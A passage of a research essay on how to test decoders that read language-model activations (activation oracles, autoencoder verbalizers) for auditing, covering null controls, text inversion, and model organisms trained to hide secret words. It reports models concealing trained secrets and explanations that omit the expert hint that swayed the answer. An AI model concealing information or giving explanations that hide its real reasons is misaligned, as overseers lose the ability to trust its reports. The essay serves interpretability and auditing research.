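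The **mean activation** contains what all the activations have in common, for example that the text is in English. Comparing a decoder against it shows whether the decoder scores well only by describing those shared features. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) already includes this comparison, since guessing the mean gives an FVE of zero. The score depends on which texts are averaged. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean over neutral prompts, such as sentences about a train departure and a vegetable garden. Against that mean, a reconstruction of a medical question could score above zero by capturing only that the topic was medical.

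An **activation from another input** is a real activation paired with the wrong text. This control rules out descriptions so generic that they would fit anything in the dataset. Denamganaï tested an autoencoder this way on 40 conversations. For each activation, the reconstructor turned the right description and the descriptions of eight activations from other conversations back into vectors. The vector from the right description was closer to the original activation in all 320 comparisons. This shows that the descriptions identify their conversation, but getting the topic right may be enough for that. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) use a harder version in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They give the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and check whether its answers differ meaningfully.

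One control replaces the real activation with an **activation from another model organism** processing the same text. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known secret or behaviour. If the decoder reports the same secret for organisms that don't have it, the report comes from the text or from the decoder's tendency to give that answer whatever the activation.

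All of these change the input to a finished decoder. The last null is a **decoder trained on shuffled pairs**. Researchers randomly reassign the answers among the training activations and train a decoder from scratch. Like the noise-trained EEG models, this null rules out a score that comes from the statistics of the training data. It requires the most compute, but activation oracles take so little to train that it is still practical.

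In *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of models explaining their own answers, Eftekharizadeh (2026) found that matching the geometry of the data is no substitute for this last control. Each prompt said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. Their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. To test whether the explanations still depended on the expert's opinion, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that encoded which option the expert had named, edited the activations along it, and measured how much the explanation's next-word probabilities changed.

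In one model, most of the fitted direction's effect did not depend on which option the expert had named. A direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The fitted direction still had a larger effect than a covariance-matched random direction in all three runs, which would normally count as a success.

### "10", "12" and "book"

A decoder that ignores its input often repeats the same answers for different inputs. In one test of an activation oracle, researchers gave a Qwen3 model arithmetic problems and asked the oracle to predict the answer before the model had written anything. They used activations from the whole prompt and from only the formatting tokens just before the reply. The oracle kept answering "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369.

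An other-input null exposes this immediately, because swapping the activations between problems doesn't change the answers. Without that null, the same oracle would have looked quite capable on a set of problems where many answers happened to be 10 or 12. The researchers did point out that the correct number might have been among the oracle's more probable answers even though it never came first, but they didn't check. Bauer and colleagues have since included a task in their benchmark, AObench, where the oracle must name the numbers in an equation.

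Blasi Núñez and colleagues found a similar tendency by comparing model organisms trained to conceal a secret word. They used 20 organisms for each of four base models and gave every organism the same neutral prompts. At each token position, they subtracted the base model's activation from the organism's and had an autoencoder's verbalizer describe the difference. They then counted how often each organism's descriptions contained each of the 20 words. In the resulting table, rows are organisms and columns are words, with correct mentions on the diagonal and false mentions everywhere else.

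Most secret words appeared considerably more often for their own organism than for the others. The main exception was "book". With Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared in 40 percent of the cases where the secret was another word. Someone who tested only the "book" organism would have counted it among the method's best results. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore advise comparing a model's descriptions with those of other fine-tuned models before interpreting them.

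The same kind of table can also show that an improvement is real. The researchers trained the verbalizer further, with a reward for naming the secret word, and tested it on seven organisms it had not trained on. For Qwen2.5-7B, correct mentions rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, while false mentions mostly stayed below 2 percent. If the verbalizer had only learned to write more concrete nouns, false mentions should have risen too. Before this training, the verbalizer mentioned "leaf" about 5 percent of the time for every test organism. After it, that stopped, but "snow" began to appear for several organisms unrelated to it, in up to 12.6 percent of descriptions.

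### Choosing the right null

A weak null can make a method look better than it is, as it would have with the MEG decoder. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) provides another example. The researchers tried to help a language model answer questions by giving it activations from a smaller model that had read the same prompt. They used a linear map to translate the activations between the models, and the translations pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. They then replaced the larger model's activations with the translated ones and counted how many of its answers to 396 questions contained the correct phrase. The control with mismatched questions used 383.

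| What replaced the larger model's activation | Answers containing the correct phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.84% |
| The same activation, reinserted | 8.84% |
| Translated activation | 0.25% |
| Translated activation, rescaled to the usual length | 0.76% |
| Translated activation from another question | 0.52% |
| Zeros | 0.25% |
| Random vector of the usual length | 0.00% |

Reinserting the model's own activation changes nothing, so the damage comes from the other vectors rather than the insertion procedure. This check is useful for any method that patches activations. A random vector of the right length still causes damage, so matching the length isn't enough to prevent it.

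The rescaled translation scores 0.76 percent, far below the 8.84 percent that the larger model reaches with nothing inserted, which is the relevant baseline here. If Zhang and Xin had compared the translation only with the random vector, which scores 0.00 percent, it could have passed for a small success. The table also shows why inserting zeros can't stand in for inserting nothing. Neither gives the larger model any information from the smaller one, but the larger model gets 35 questions right with nothing inserted and only one with zeros.

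The rescaled translation yields about three correct answers, and about two when the questions are mismatched. I don't think these counts are evidence of a signal. Zhang and Xin, however, interpret the result with mismatched questions as a sign that any remaining signal depends on using the right question.

### Narrowing the channel

Beating a null shows that a decoder uses some information from its input, but not how much. Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) worried that a better image generator or language model could improve reconstructions of images or text from fMRI scans without extracting anything more from the brain. In *BrainBits*, they developed a way to measure how much information these systems use. They recommend reporting a random baseline, a ceiling, and a curve that shows how performance changes as less information from the scan gets through.

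The baseline comes from replacing the scans with random numbers from a standard normal distribution and repeating both training and reconstruction. The output then reflects only what the system has learned about its typical material. The ceiling comes from giving the image generator the internal codes of the true image instead of codes decoded from the scan. This is the best the system could do if it decoded the scan perfectly, and it can be surprisingly low because the generator is imperfect.

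The curve requires a bottleneck. A linear map $g_L$ compresses each scan $x_i$ to $L$ numbers, and the rest of the system, $f$, has to work from those. Mayo and colleagues train the map to make the reconstructions as good as possible:

$$\max_{g_L} \sum_i s\big(f(g_L(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the true image or text and $s$ is the measure of quality. They repeat this for different values of $L$. If performance is already near its maximum at a small $L$, the system needs little of the recording to get its score.

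One image decoder that takes about 14,000 voxels as input kept between 75 and 100 percent of its performance, depending on the measure, with a bottleneck of only 50 numbers. Those numbers were partly redundant, and about 16 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of their variation. The decoder therefore left most of the recording unused, and much of the detail in its pictures came from the generator. It could still have learned a good deal about the image, because 50 numbers can in principle distinguish far more images than any dataset contains.

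The text decoder by Tang and colleagues was harder to assess because its scores were close to the baseline. With random numbers in place of scans, it scored about 0.18 on BLEU, 0.14 on METEOR and 0.79 on BERTScore. Its word error rate was about 1.1, which means it made more errors than there were words to decode. With a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers per scan, instead of the full system's roughly 90,000, it recovered 50 percent of its performance on BERTScore, 26 percent on BLEU and 20 percent on METEOR. These percentages presumably refer to the improvement over the random baseline, since the baseline's raw BERTScore is nearly as high as the full system's. The bottleneck of 1,000 had 5 to 20 effective dimensions, depending on the person.

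Two features of the method make these numbers harder to interpret. This decoder has no ceiling, because it scores candidate words and has no internal code that researchers could replace with the correct one. The bottleneck also restricts only information about content, because Mayo and colleagues kept the original models that estimate when each word occurs.

The sample texts are at least as informative as the scores. In one passage, the speaker says that two people went to college. With a bottleneck of one number, the decoder wrote about someone who "ran to the bathroom and threw up". With 100 numbers, it mentioned moving out of state for college. With the full scan, it mentioned a university and a degree in psychology, though the original doesn't mention a psychology degree. The topic got closer to the original as more information got through, but the fluency and the amount of detail hardly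 changed.

The same design would work for verbalizers. The baseline is a verbalizer trained and tested on random vectors. For the curve, researchers could compress an activation $h$ of several thousand numbers to $k$ numbers and expand it again before the verbalizer receives it:

$$\tilde h = BAh, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times k}$$

They would train $A$ and $B$ together with the verbalizer for several values of $k$. If ten numbers were enough to reach the full score, the activation would be supplying something like the topic, and the verbalizer would probably be adding the rest.

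The highest score a decoder can reach depends on the task. It is 100 percent when the target is a secret word, but for most other questions nobody knows how much of the answer the activation contains. A probe trained on the same activations gives a lower bound, since any information it extracts must be in them. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly exceeded them.

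Bauer and colleagues also report something close to a BrainBits curve, though they vary the number of activations instead of their size. They asked an oracle why a model was about to revise its reasoning. The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it had only the last activation and 2.10 when it had the last 50. The oracle clearly uses the additional activations, but they also make the text easier to recover, so the improvement doesn't show that the oracle was reading the model's reasons.

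### Putting scores on a common scale

With a null and a ceiling, researchers can calculate how far a decoder gets from one to the other:

$$S = \frac{s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{null}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{null}}}$$

A normalised score of 0 means the real input made no difference, and 1 means the decoder did as well as possible. A negative score means it did worse than the null.

Suppose an image decoder scores 0.68 on two measures of similarity, CLIP and DreamSim. For one of the systems that Mayo and colleagues studied, CLIP ranges from a baseline of 0.48 to a ceiling of 0.88, and DreamSim from 0.15 to 0.75. The normalised scores are

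$$S_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{0.68 - 0.48}{0.88 - 0.48} = 0.50, \qquad S_{\text{DreamSim}} = \frac{0.68 - 0.15}{0.75 - 0.15} \approx 0.88$$

The same raw number is halfway to the ceiling on one measure and most of the way there on the other.

The Chinese fMRI decoder by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues scores low on this calculation. Its BERTScore is 0.536 against a null of 0.519, which is only 0.04 of the distance from the null to a ceiling of 1. On the measure of sentence meaning, it scores 0.413 against a null of 0.268, which gives 0.20. Even a perfect paraphrase wouldn't reach a ceiling of 1, so the true values are somewhat higher.

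Bauer and colleagues' improvements to their oracles raised the average chance-adjusted score on AObench from 0.244 to 0.435. If 1 is a perfect score, the best version is still less than halfway from chance to perfect.

A weak null inflates a normalised score. The score also becomes unstable when the null is close to the ceiling, because a small error in either then changes it greatly. Researchers should therefore publish the three raw scores along with the normalised one.

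### Chance depends on the scoring rule

A decoder that makes several attempts has several chances to be right by luck. If it guesses independently and uniformly among $m$ labels and gets credit when any of $n$ guesses is correct, its expected accuracy is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{n}$$

With one guess among 10 labels, this is 10 percent. With 32 guesses, it is $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97 percent.

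Ghandeharioun and colleagues test whether Patchscopes can extract facts such as a country's currency. They insert the activation at each layer of the second run in turn and generate up to 20 tokens each time. They count the extraction as correct if any of these texts contains the fact, whereas the probe they compare it with makes only one prediction. Patchscopes did significantly better on six of twelve tasks, but part of that advantage could come from the extra attempts.

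In another experiment, on questions that require two steps of reasoning, a question counted as solved if any combination of source layer and insertion layer produced the answer. The model, Vicuna 13B, has 40 layers, which makes 1,600 combinations. The method solved 50 percent of 46 questions, compared with 20 percent for the model's ordinary answers, which got one attempt each. If each combination had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one of the 1,600 would succeed about 80 percent of the time.

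Real guesses aren't independent, because inserting the same activation at neighbouring layers tends to produce similar text. Li and colleagues also scored Patchscopes on all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In one of their datasets, about invented people, each attribute had at most 10 possible values. Independent uniform guessing would have reached about 97 percent, but Patchscopes scored between 18 and 47 percent. So the formula can't replace a measured null. Finding the chance score for a particular decoder requires running the null with the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule.

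Li and colleagues found signs that the extra attempts help. When they assigned attributes to invented people at random, Patchscopes produced the right favourite sport in 24 percent of cases and the right board game in 27 percent, but almost never the right food or drink. They attribute the higher rates for sports and board games to the small number of possible answers. In a separate experiment on real athletes, Patchscopes produced the right sport 73 percent of the time when a correct answer from any layer counted, but only about 20 percent of the time with a single source layer and a single insertion layer. Some of that drop may be due to the choice of layers.

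The table of secret words has the same feature, since a mention counted if any of four descriptions contained the word. If the four descriptions were independent, a 40 percent false-mention rate for "book" would correspond to about 12 percent per description. Organisms can still be compared fairly because each had four attempts.

A scoring rule can also hide a signal. Bauer and colleagues noticed that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, this bias gave an accuracy of 0.50, or chance. But the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, so its AUROC was 0.83.

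### Permutation tests

Even with the right null, a difference can be luck. A permutation test measures how often luck alone would produce a result as good as the one observed. Researchers score each description against its own correct answer and take the average, $T$. They then reassign the correct answers among the descriptions at random, calculate the average again, and repeat this $B$ times, typically several thousand. If $T_b$ is the average in round $b$, then

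$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1 + B}$$

estimates the probability of scoring at least $T$ if the descriptions had no connection to the answers. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the original arrangement as one of the possibilities, so $p$ is never zero.

If 20 organisms have 20 different secret words, one of which is "book", a decoder that always answers "book" gets exactly one right. It still gets one right after any reassignment of the words, so $p = 1$, and the test correctly finds no evidence. Another decoder might name each of the 20 words once and get six right. A random reassignment would give it one match on average, and six or more only about 6 times in 10,000. The test accounts for answers the decoder gives often, because reassignment moves the correct answers and leaves the decoder's answers in place. It needs no further runs of the decoder.

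The test requires researchers to shuffle independent units. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave each organism 20 prompts, but a language model's activation at a given position depends only on the text up to that point. Within an organism, the activations before the user's prompt begins are therefore identical for all 20 prompts, and 20 correct descriptions from one of those positions count as only one success. Shuffling the descriptions individually would greatly overstate the evidence, so researchers have to shuffle the secret words between whole organisms.

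A small $p$ is evidence that a connection exists, but not that it is large or that it comes from anything more interesting than the prompt. Eftekharizadeh therefore also requires the null's effect to be less than half of the real effect, even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. The direction whose scrambled version reproduced 61 to 76 percent of its effect fails this test, although it beat the random direction.

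### When a decoder fails to beat its null

A decoder can also fail to report something that the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on activations from a model with a secret word were worse at naming that word than other oracles, although they had expected them to be better. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35 percent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

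Linear probes could still find the word inside an oracle that failed to output it, and the researchers traced the failure to the later stages, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. Perhaps the oracle learns to ignore a word that appears in every training example because it never helps distinguish one answer from another. An auditor who compared such an oracle with a null model could easily conclude that the target had no secret. A probe trained on the same activations can reveal the mistake, but only if the auditor already knows which word to look for.

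## Does the decoder read the model's state or just recover the prompt?

A decoder that beats its null models has used information from the activation, but that information may just be the prompt. In text inversion, the decoder recovers the input text and answers from that. A decoder that does this will still pass tests that replace the activation with noise or with an activation from another text. A correct answer is therefore little evidence that the decoder read anything beyond the prompt when the question can be answered from the input alone.

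Activation oracles are especially prone to recovering text instead of reading the model's state, since about 600,000 of their million training examples ask for nearby words. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes the ambiguity this can cause. Suppose a model has just written "modular arithmetic" and is about to correct itself. If the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, it may have detected the uncertainty or just recovered those two words and built a plausible answer around them.

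Denamganaï states formally when a correct answer can show more than this. Let $A_{\text{input}}$ be the set of statements that the transcript settles, and let $A_X$ be the set that $X$ settles, where $X$ is whatever a monitor reads. If $X$ includes the transcript as well as activations, the monitor can outperform someone who reads only the transcript on the statements in

$$A_X \setminus A_{\text{input}}$$

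and nowhere else. These are the statements that $X$ settles and the transcript leaves open. The sentiment of a film review is not among them, so a decoder that reports it correctly has shown no advantage over reading the review. A monitor that reads only activations can even do worse than a transcript reader, because an activation need not preserve every detail of the text.

### Answering from the text alone

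A simple check for this problem is to give a language model the benchmark's text and questions, without any activations, and score its answers. Li and colleagues did this for six factual tasks, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport, that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each as both target and verbalizer. The trained verbalizer followed Pan and colleagues' method and received one layer's activations for the whole input. The text-only baseline was the same model without that training, with the input and the question in its prompt. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

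| Task | Llama, verbalizer | Llama, text only | Ministral, verbalizer | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
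| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The baseline tied with the verbalizer on Llama and beat it on Ministral. Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 and 0.27, even when every insertion layer was tried.

Li and colleagues conclude that neither method outperforms the baseline. That is true of the scores averaged across tasks, but on Llama the trained verbalizer was significantly better than the baseline on both athlete tasks, which contain 2,432 of the 3,636 questions. If every question counts equally, instead of every task, the verbalizer leads on Llama by about 0.71 to 0.66 and still trails on Ministral by about 0.66 to 0.69.

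The verbalizer's lead on Llama could come from the format of the answers. The verbalizer was trained to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary chat model may reach the 20-token limit before naming the sport. Li and colleagues mention this handicap. Scoring longer answers from the baseline would show how much of the lead this handicap explains.

The baseline also doesn't show how the verbalizer produced its answers. It may have read the currency from the activation or inferred it from the country's name, and it would output the same word in either case.

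### Rebuilding the text first

Text inversion is a strong objection only if activations hold enough of the text to answer from. To test this, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the input from layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million short passages. Given the activations of every token, the models reconstructed the input almost verbatim, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, but the best score from a single activation was 13.

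Among the poor reconstructions, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and the sister of Percy and Eric Snow became the sister of Michael and Joe Swan. The inverter kept the sentence structure but replaced the names with others of the same kind. A verbalizer working from such a reconstruction would get the topic right but the details wrong.

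Next, Li and colleagues gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model, without activations, and asked it the same six kinds of question. It averaged 0.64 with the full reconstructions, the same as the trained verbalizer, and about 0.3 with single-activation reconstructions. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with its many attempts, but about 0.1 with one source layer and one insertion layer.

At layer 15, the trained verbalizer beats inversion by 0.68 to 0.58 on athletes' positions and by 0.83 to 0.76 on sports. These results don't quite support their claim that inversion always wins when both methods use one layer. Text inversion can explain most of the benchmark, but whether it can explain the athlete tasks remains open.

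*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) turns this control into a method. Its inverter reconstructs a text from the final token's activation without receiving any question, and a separate model answers questions from that text alone. A leading question therefore cannot distort the reconstruction, and an analyst can inspect the reconstructed text. However, the inverter learns to reproduce the input, which an analyst usually already has.

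### The same words in a different state

Jakkli and colleagues tried to build tasks where recovering nearby text wouldn't help. They took the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3-32B and ran it on ordinary reasoning instead of on models with planted secrets.

In one test, the target model worked on logic puzzles and word problems that either contained all the necessary information or lacked some of it. For instance, one version of a problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. From 25 such pairs, the researchers took 54 phrases that don't reveal whether the problem is complete, such as "That means we only need to". They asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. In a third condition, the model worked on the incomplete problem, but the researchers replaced its words at the point of the test with the exact words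 from its run on the complete problem.

| Problem | Words at the tested position | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete run | 57% |

The gap between the first two rows is weak evidence that the oracle detects the model's confusion, because the wording also differed between those runs. When the wording was identical, the gap disappeared, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly named the missing information.

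The oracle failed this test even though it could have passed by recovering the prompt, since the earlier text still differed between the two runs. But without a probe on the same activations, we don't know whether the activations at a phrase like "That means we only need to" contain any information about the missing dimensions, so we can't tell how well any decoder could have done.

The researchers also asked the oracle why a model was about to backtrack, or question or abandon its current reasoning. They collected 2,300 cases where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one, the model gives −4006 as its final result and then writes "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." The oracle received only the activations for "-4006." and had to explain what the model was about to question.

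Its explanation was correct and specific in 230 cases, or 10 percent. The researchers then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 100, or between 4 and 5 percent of the total. The remaining cases are some evidence that the decoder reads more than the text, although a stronger language model might have removed more of them.

In a related comparison on 181 cases, a language model that received only the tested words explained none correctly, and one that also received the user's prompt explained 51 (28 percent). Jakkli and colleagues conclude that the oracle outperforms both, but the result is harder to interpret. The oracle succeeded in only 10 percent of cases overall, so the 181 were presumably cases it had mostly got right, which favours it.

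To test more directly what the oracle was using, they took some cases it had explained correctly and edited the model's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason for backtracking. They left the words at the tested position unchanged. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, using an algebraic identity in the original version and the last digit in the edited one. The oracle received the activations for ". Wait," in both versions, but its answer changed from the use of algebraic identities to doubts about the result "beyond the last digit".

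The words "units digit" came immediately before the test position, which weakens this apparent success. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of the 15 edited cases, each time restating a word from just before the tested tokens. It didn't update its answer in five cases and changed to a wrong answer in two.

The eight successes don't really count against the oracle. A model's doubts are usually about what it has just written, so an oracle that read the doubt directly would often use the same words as the text. The edit changed both the text and the model's state, so the oracle could have updated correctly by reading either one.

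### Where the oracle beat a text reader

In the same study, the oracle did better on some tasks than a language model working from text. When the oracle chose among four possible reasons for a change in reasoning, it was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the language model. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

The oracle also predicted neighbouring tokens better than the text reader did. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra tokens, was 0.38 for the next tokens, against the text reader's 0.30. For the previous tokens, the scores were 0.45 and 0.20.

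In both experiments, the text reader received only the words whose activations the oracle had, often little more than ". Wait". An oracle that recovers the preceding sentence, which is text inversion, has a large advantage over such a reader. The result shows that the oracle extracts earlier text from later activations. An auditor has the whole transcript, so a text-only baseline for auditing should get it too.

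A more persuasive experiment used steering, which means adding a vector that represents a concept, in this case pirates, to a model's activations while it writes. At a high strength, the model began to write "Ahoy, matey!" At a lower strength, its reply about its day was almost the same as without steering, and a language model given the reply detected no change, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea".

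Here the text stayed almost constant while the state changed, so text inversion can't easily explain the oracle's answer. But the experiment is an easy test, because it pushes the activations in a single direction that represents one concept, which may be much simpler to read than a doubt that arises during a calculation. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that oracles do well on model organisms for a similar reason, because training a secret into a model may shift its activations in much the same way.

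### Answer bias, short windows and better readers

Bauer and colleagues, including Nanda and Karvonen, think some of these tests made the oracles look worse than they are. They attribute near-chance results on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) largely to the oracles' habit of answering "No". In their own version of the task, this habit hid an AUROC of 0.83.

That habit doesn't explain the earlier result. Jakkli and colleagues used everyday moral dilemmas where a hint about the user's preference flipped the model's answer but the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Given the activations of the whole reply, the oracle separated the flipped answers from the others with an AUROC of 0.60. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank, so a general leaning towards "No" doesn't lower it.

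The small sample is a more likely explanation. The test used ten prompts with the hint and ten without, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.13. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85. That range includes both chance and the 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues found, so the two results don't conflict. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its training examples, which makes that score a poor guide to what the activations contained.

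The objection about short windows is stronger. Jakkli and colleagues gave the oracle only a handful of activations when they asked about backtracking. Bauer and colleagues gave it longer windows and compared it with a text-only baseline, in which Qwen3-8B answered the same question from the full text. The oracle matched the baseline with about 20 activations and beat it with 50.

Even if Qwen3-8B answers better from a decoder's descriptions than from the text, a stronger model might do just as well from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing show how much the choice of reader matters. They collected blog posts, old prose and essays by language learners, removed any that gave away the answer, and asked Qwen3-8B for the author's age group, the historical period or the writer's native language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B did better with an autoencoder's descriptions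 of its own activations than with the documents. They call this latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that the model has but can't state when asked.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with the documents alone than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions. The information was in the text, but Qwen3-8B couldn't extract it by reading. The descriptions are useful to an auditor who has only the smaller model, but an auditor with access to Opus would do better to give it the document. The relevant baseline is therefore the best text reader available to the auditor.

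A transcript-only baseline may be hard to beat on some questions about behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a later study by Karvonen and others in which several activation-based methods, including autoencoders, did no better than that baseline at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the oracle's training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part, while the oracle received activations from only the first. They told Sonnet to write questions that are hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the older question-and-answer data with these questions raised the oracle's score on AObench from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any of their changes.

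Some of the benchmark's own tasks also involve text the model hasn't written yet. For instance, the oracle has to predict which answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or whether the model is about to backtrack.

This is an improvement because an oracle can't copy words that the model hasn't written yet. But a good reader, especially a copy of the model writing the text, can often guess how it will continue. In an early run, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task using the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of that run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held on all tasks, they say, oracles would still be useful for locating information in particular activations and for comparing models, but for monitoring they would be no better than a model that reads the text.

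### One text, three models

Text readers are so hard to rule out because a model's activations depend only on its weights and its input. For a model $M$ and an input $x$,

$$h = f_M(x)$$

so a reader with the text and a copy of the model could, in principle, compute everything the activation contains. As long as $M$ stays the same, the state can change only if the text changes somewhere. That is the weakness of the missing-information test and the edited reasoning. Both kept the words at the tested position fixed, but the words before them differed, and an oracle may be able to recover those. The AObench task that pairs identical tokens with different earlier text has the same limitation.

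The solution is to hold the entire text fixed and change the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this with four base models in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used three versions of each, trained to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever writing it. They applied verbalizers from autoencoders trained on the original base models, without changing them.

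One experiment compared descriptions of activations from three versions of Gemma 3 12B, each with a different secret word. The activations came from the chat formatting and the user's message, which were the same for all three versions. The prompts asked for the secret word but contained none of the three. At one token in the prompt, the first version's description mentioned trivia about the moon, the second's listed word associations for "ship", and the third's referred to snow and ice.

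| Base model | Descriptions with the model's own word | Descriptions with another version's word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The text and the verbalizer were the same for all three versions, and no question suggested an answer, so the difference between the columns has to come from the activations. Torrielli and colleagues point out that text inversion cannot explain this difference.

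The result covers only three concrete nouns trained into the models, and even then most descriptions didn't mention the word. It also shows that the activation contains the idea of a ship, but not that the model is hiding it. Still, it answers the strong version of the objection, that verbalizers only recover text. The table of 20 secret words by Blasi Núñez and colleagues uses the same design and supports the same conclusion, although their verbalizer received differences between activations.

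The general rule for designing a test is to hold the text fixed and vary the state. A decoder passes if its answer changes along with the state and changes to the right thing. In symbols, if $h_1$ and $h_2$ come from two models reading the same text, and $z_1$ is a statement true only of the first, the quantity to measure is

$$\Delta = P(z_1 \mid h_1) - P(z_1 \mid h_2)$$

A decoder that only recovers the text has $\Delta = 0$, however well it does so. For Gemma 3 27B and its secret words, $\Delta$ was about 25 percentage points.

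Fine-tuning and steering both vary the state. Li and colleagues suggest a third method that needs no special training. Researchers could look for inputs that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when prompted normally, then test whether the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations.

A $\Delta$ near zero is informative only if the two states differ in the relevant respect at the chosen position. A probe that can distinguish them would establish this, and it would have made the failure on missing information much more informative.

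A workshop version of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) recommends that evaluations of oracles include, as standard, tasks that control for text inversion and a run without activations. Auditors can apply the same idea to a suspicious model if they have an earlier version of it, by running the same transcript through both and having the decoder describe the activations from each. A claim that appears equally often for both versions may still be true, but the decoder could have got it from the transcript.

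## Does the decoder report the model's knowledge or its own?

In the example of Alice Harlow, the verbalizer could answer "Norway" after recovering only her name, if it had learned the same fact as its target. The weight of the answer as evidence for reading is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{Norway} \mid \text{the decoder read the country})}{P(\text{Norway} \mid \text{the decoder remembered the country})}$$

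When the model and the decoder both know a fact, this ratio is about 1, so the decoder's answer favours neither explanation. Asking a thousand similar questions doesn't help, because the ratio is about 1 for each answer.

Calculations raise the same problem. In one of their tests, Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics questions with just a number, and an autoencoder's verbalizer described the model's activation immediately before the answer. Another language model then judged whether the description mentioned a plausible technique for the question, such as Vieta's formula. A verbalizer that had recovered only the question from the activation could supply such a technique itself, and it would get full credit even if Qwen3-8B had used a different one or guessed.

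### Facts about people who don't exist

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target had learned. They built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Other language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers trained the target on them. They then had the target read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", placed the resulting activations after a phrase such as "The country of origin for", and asked the verbalizer to complete the statement. The verbalizer had learned to read activations by Pan and colleagues' method but had not been trained on the biographies.

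The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket. A model with no information about him could guess much of this from his name. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes at random, so he becomes a Frenchman who likes skiing. His name is now misleading, though a guess at a popular sport could still be right by luck. In the fantasy version everything is made up, including the words, so no model could guess that Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

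These are the trained verbalizer's scores with Llama 3.1, in percent. For the "Shuffled, original answers" column, the target had learned the shuffled attributes, but the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the original ones.

| Attribute | Original | Shuffled | Shuffled, original answers | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72 | 3 | 94 | 0 |
| Food | 19 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
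| Drink | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Music genre | 33 | 6 | 49 | 0 |
| Sport | 29 | 8 | 36 | 0 |
| Board game | 42 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

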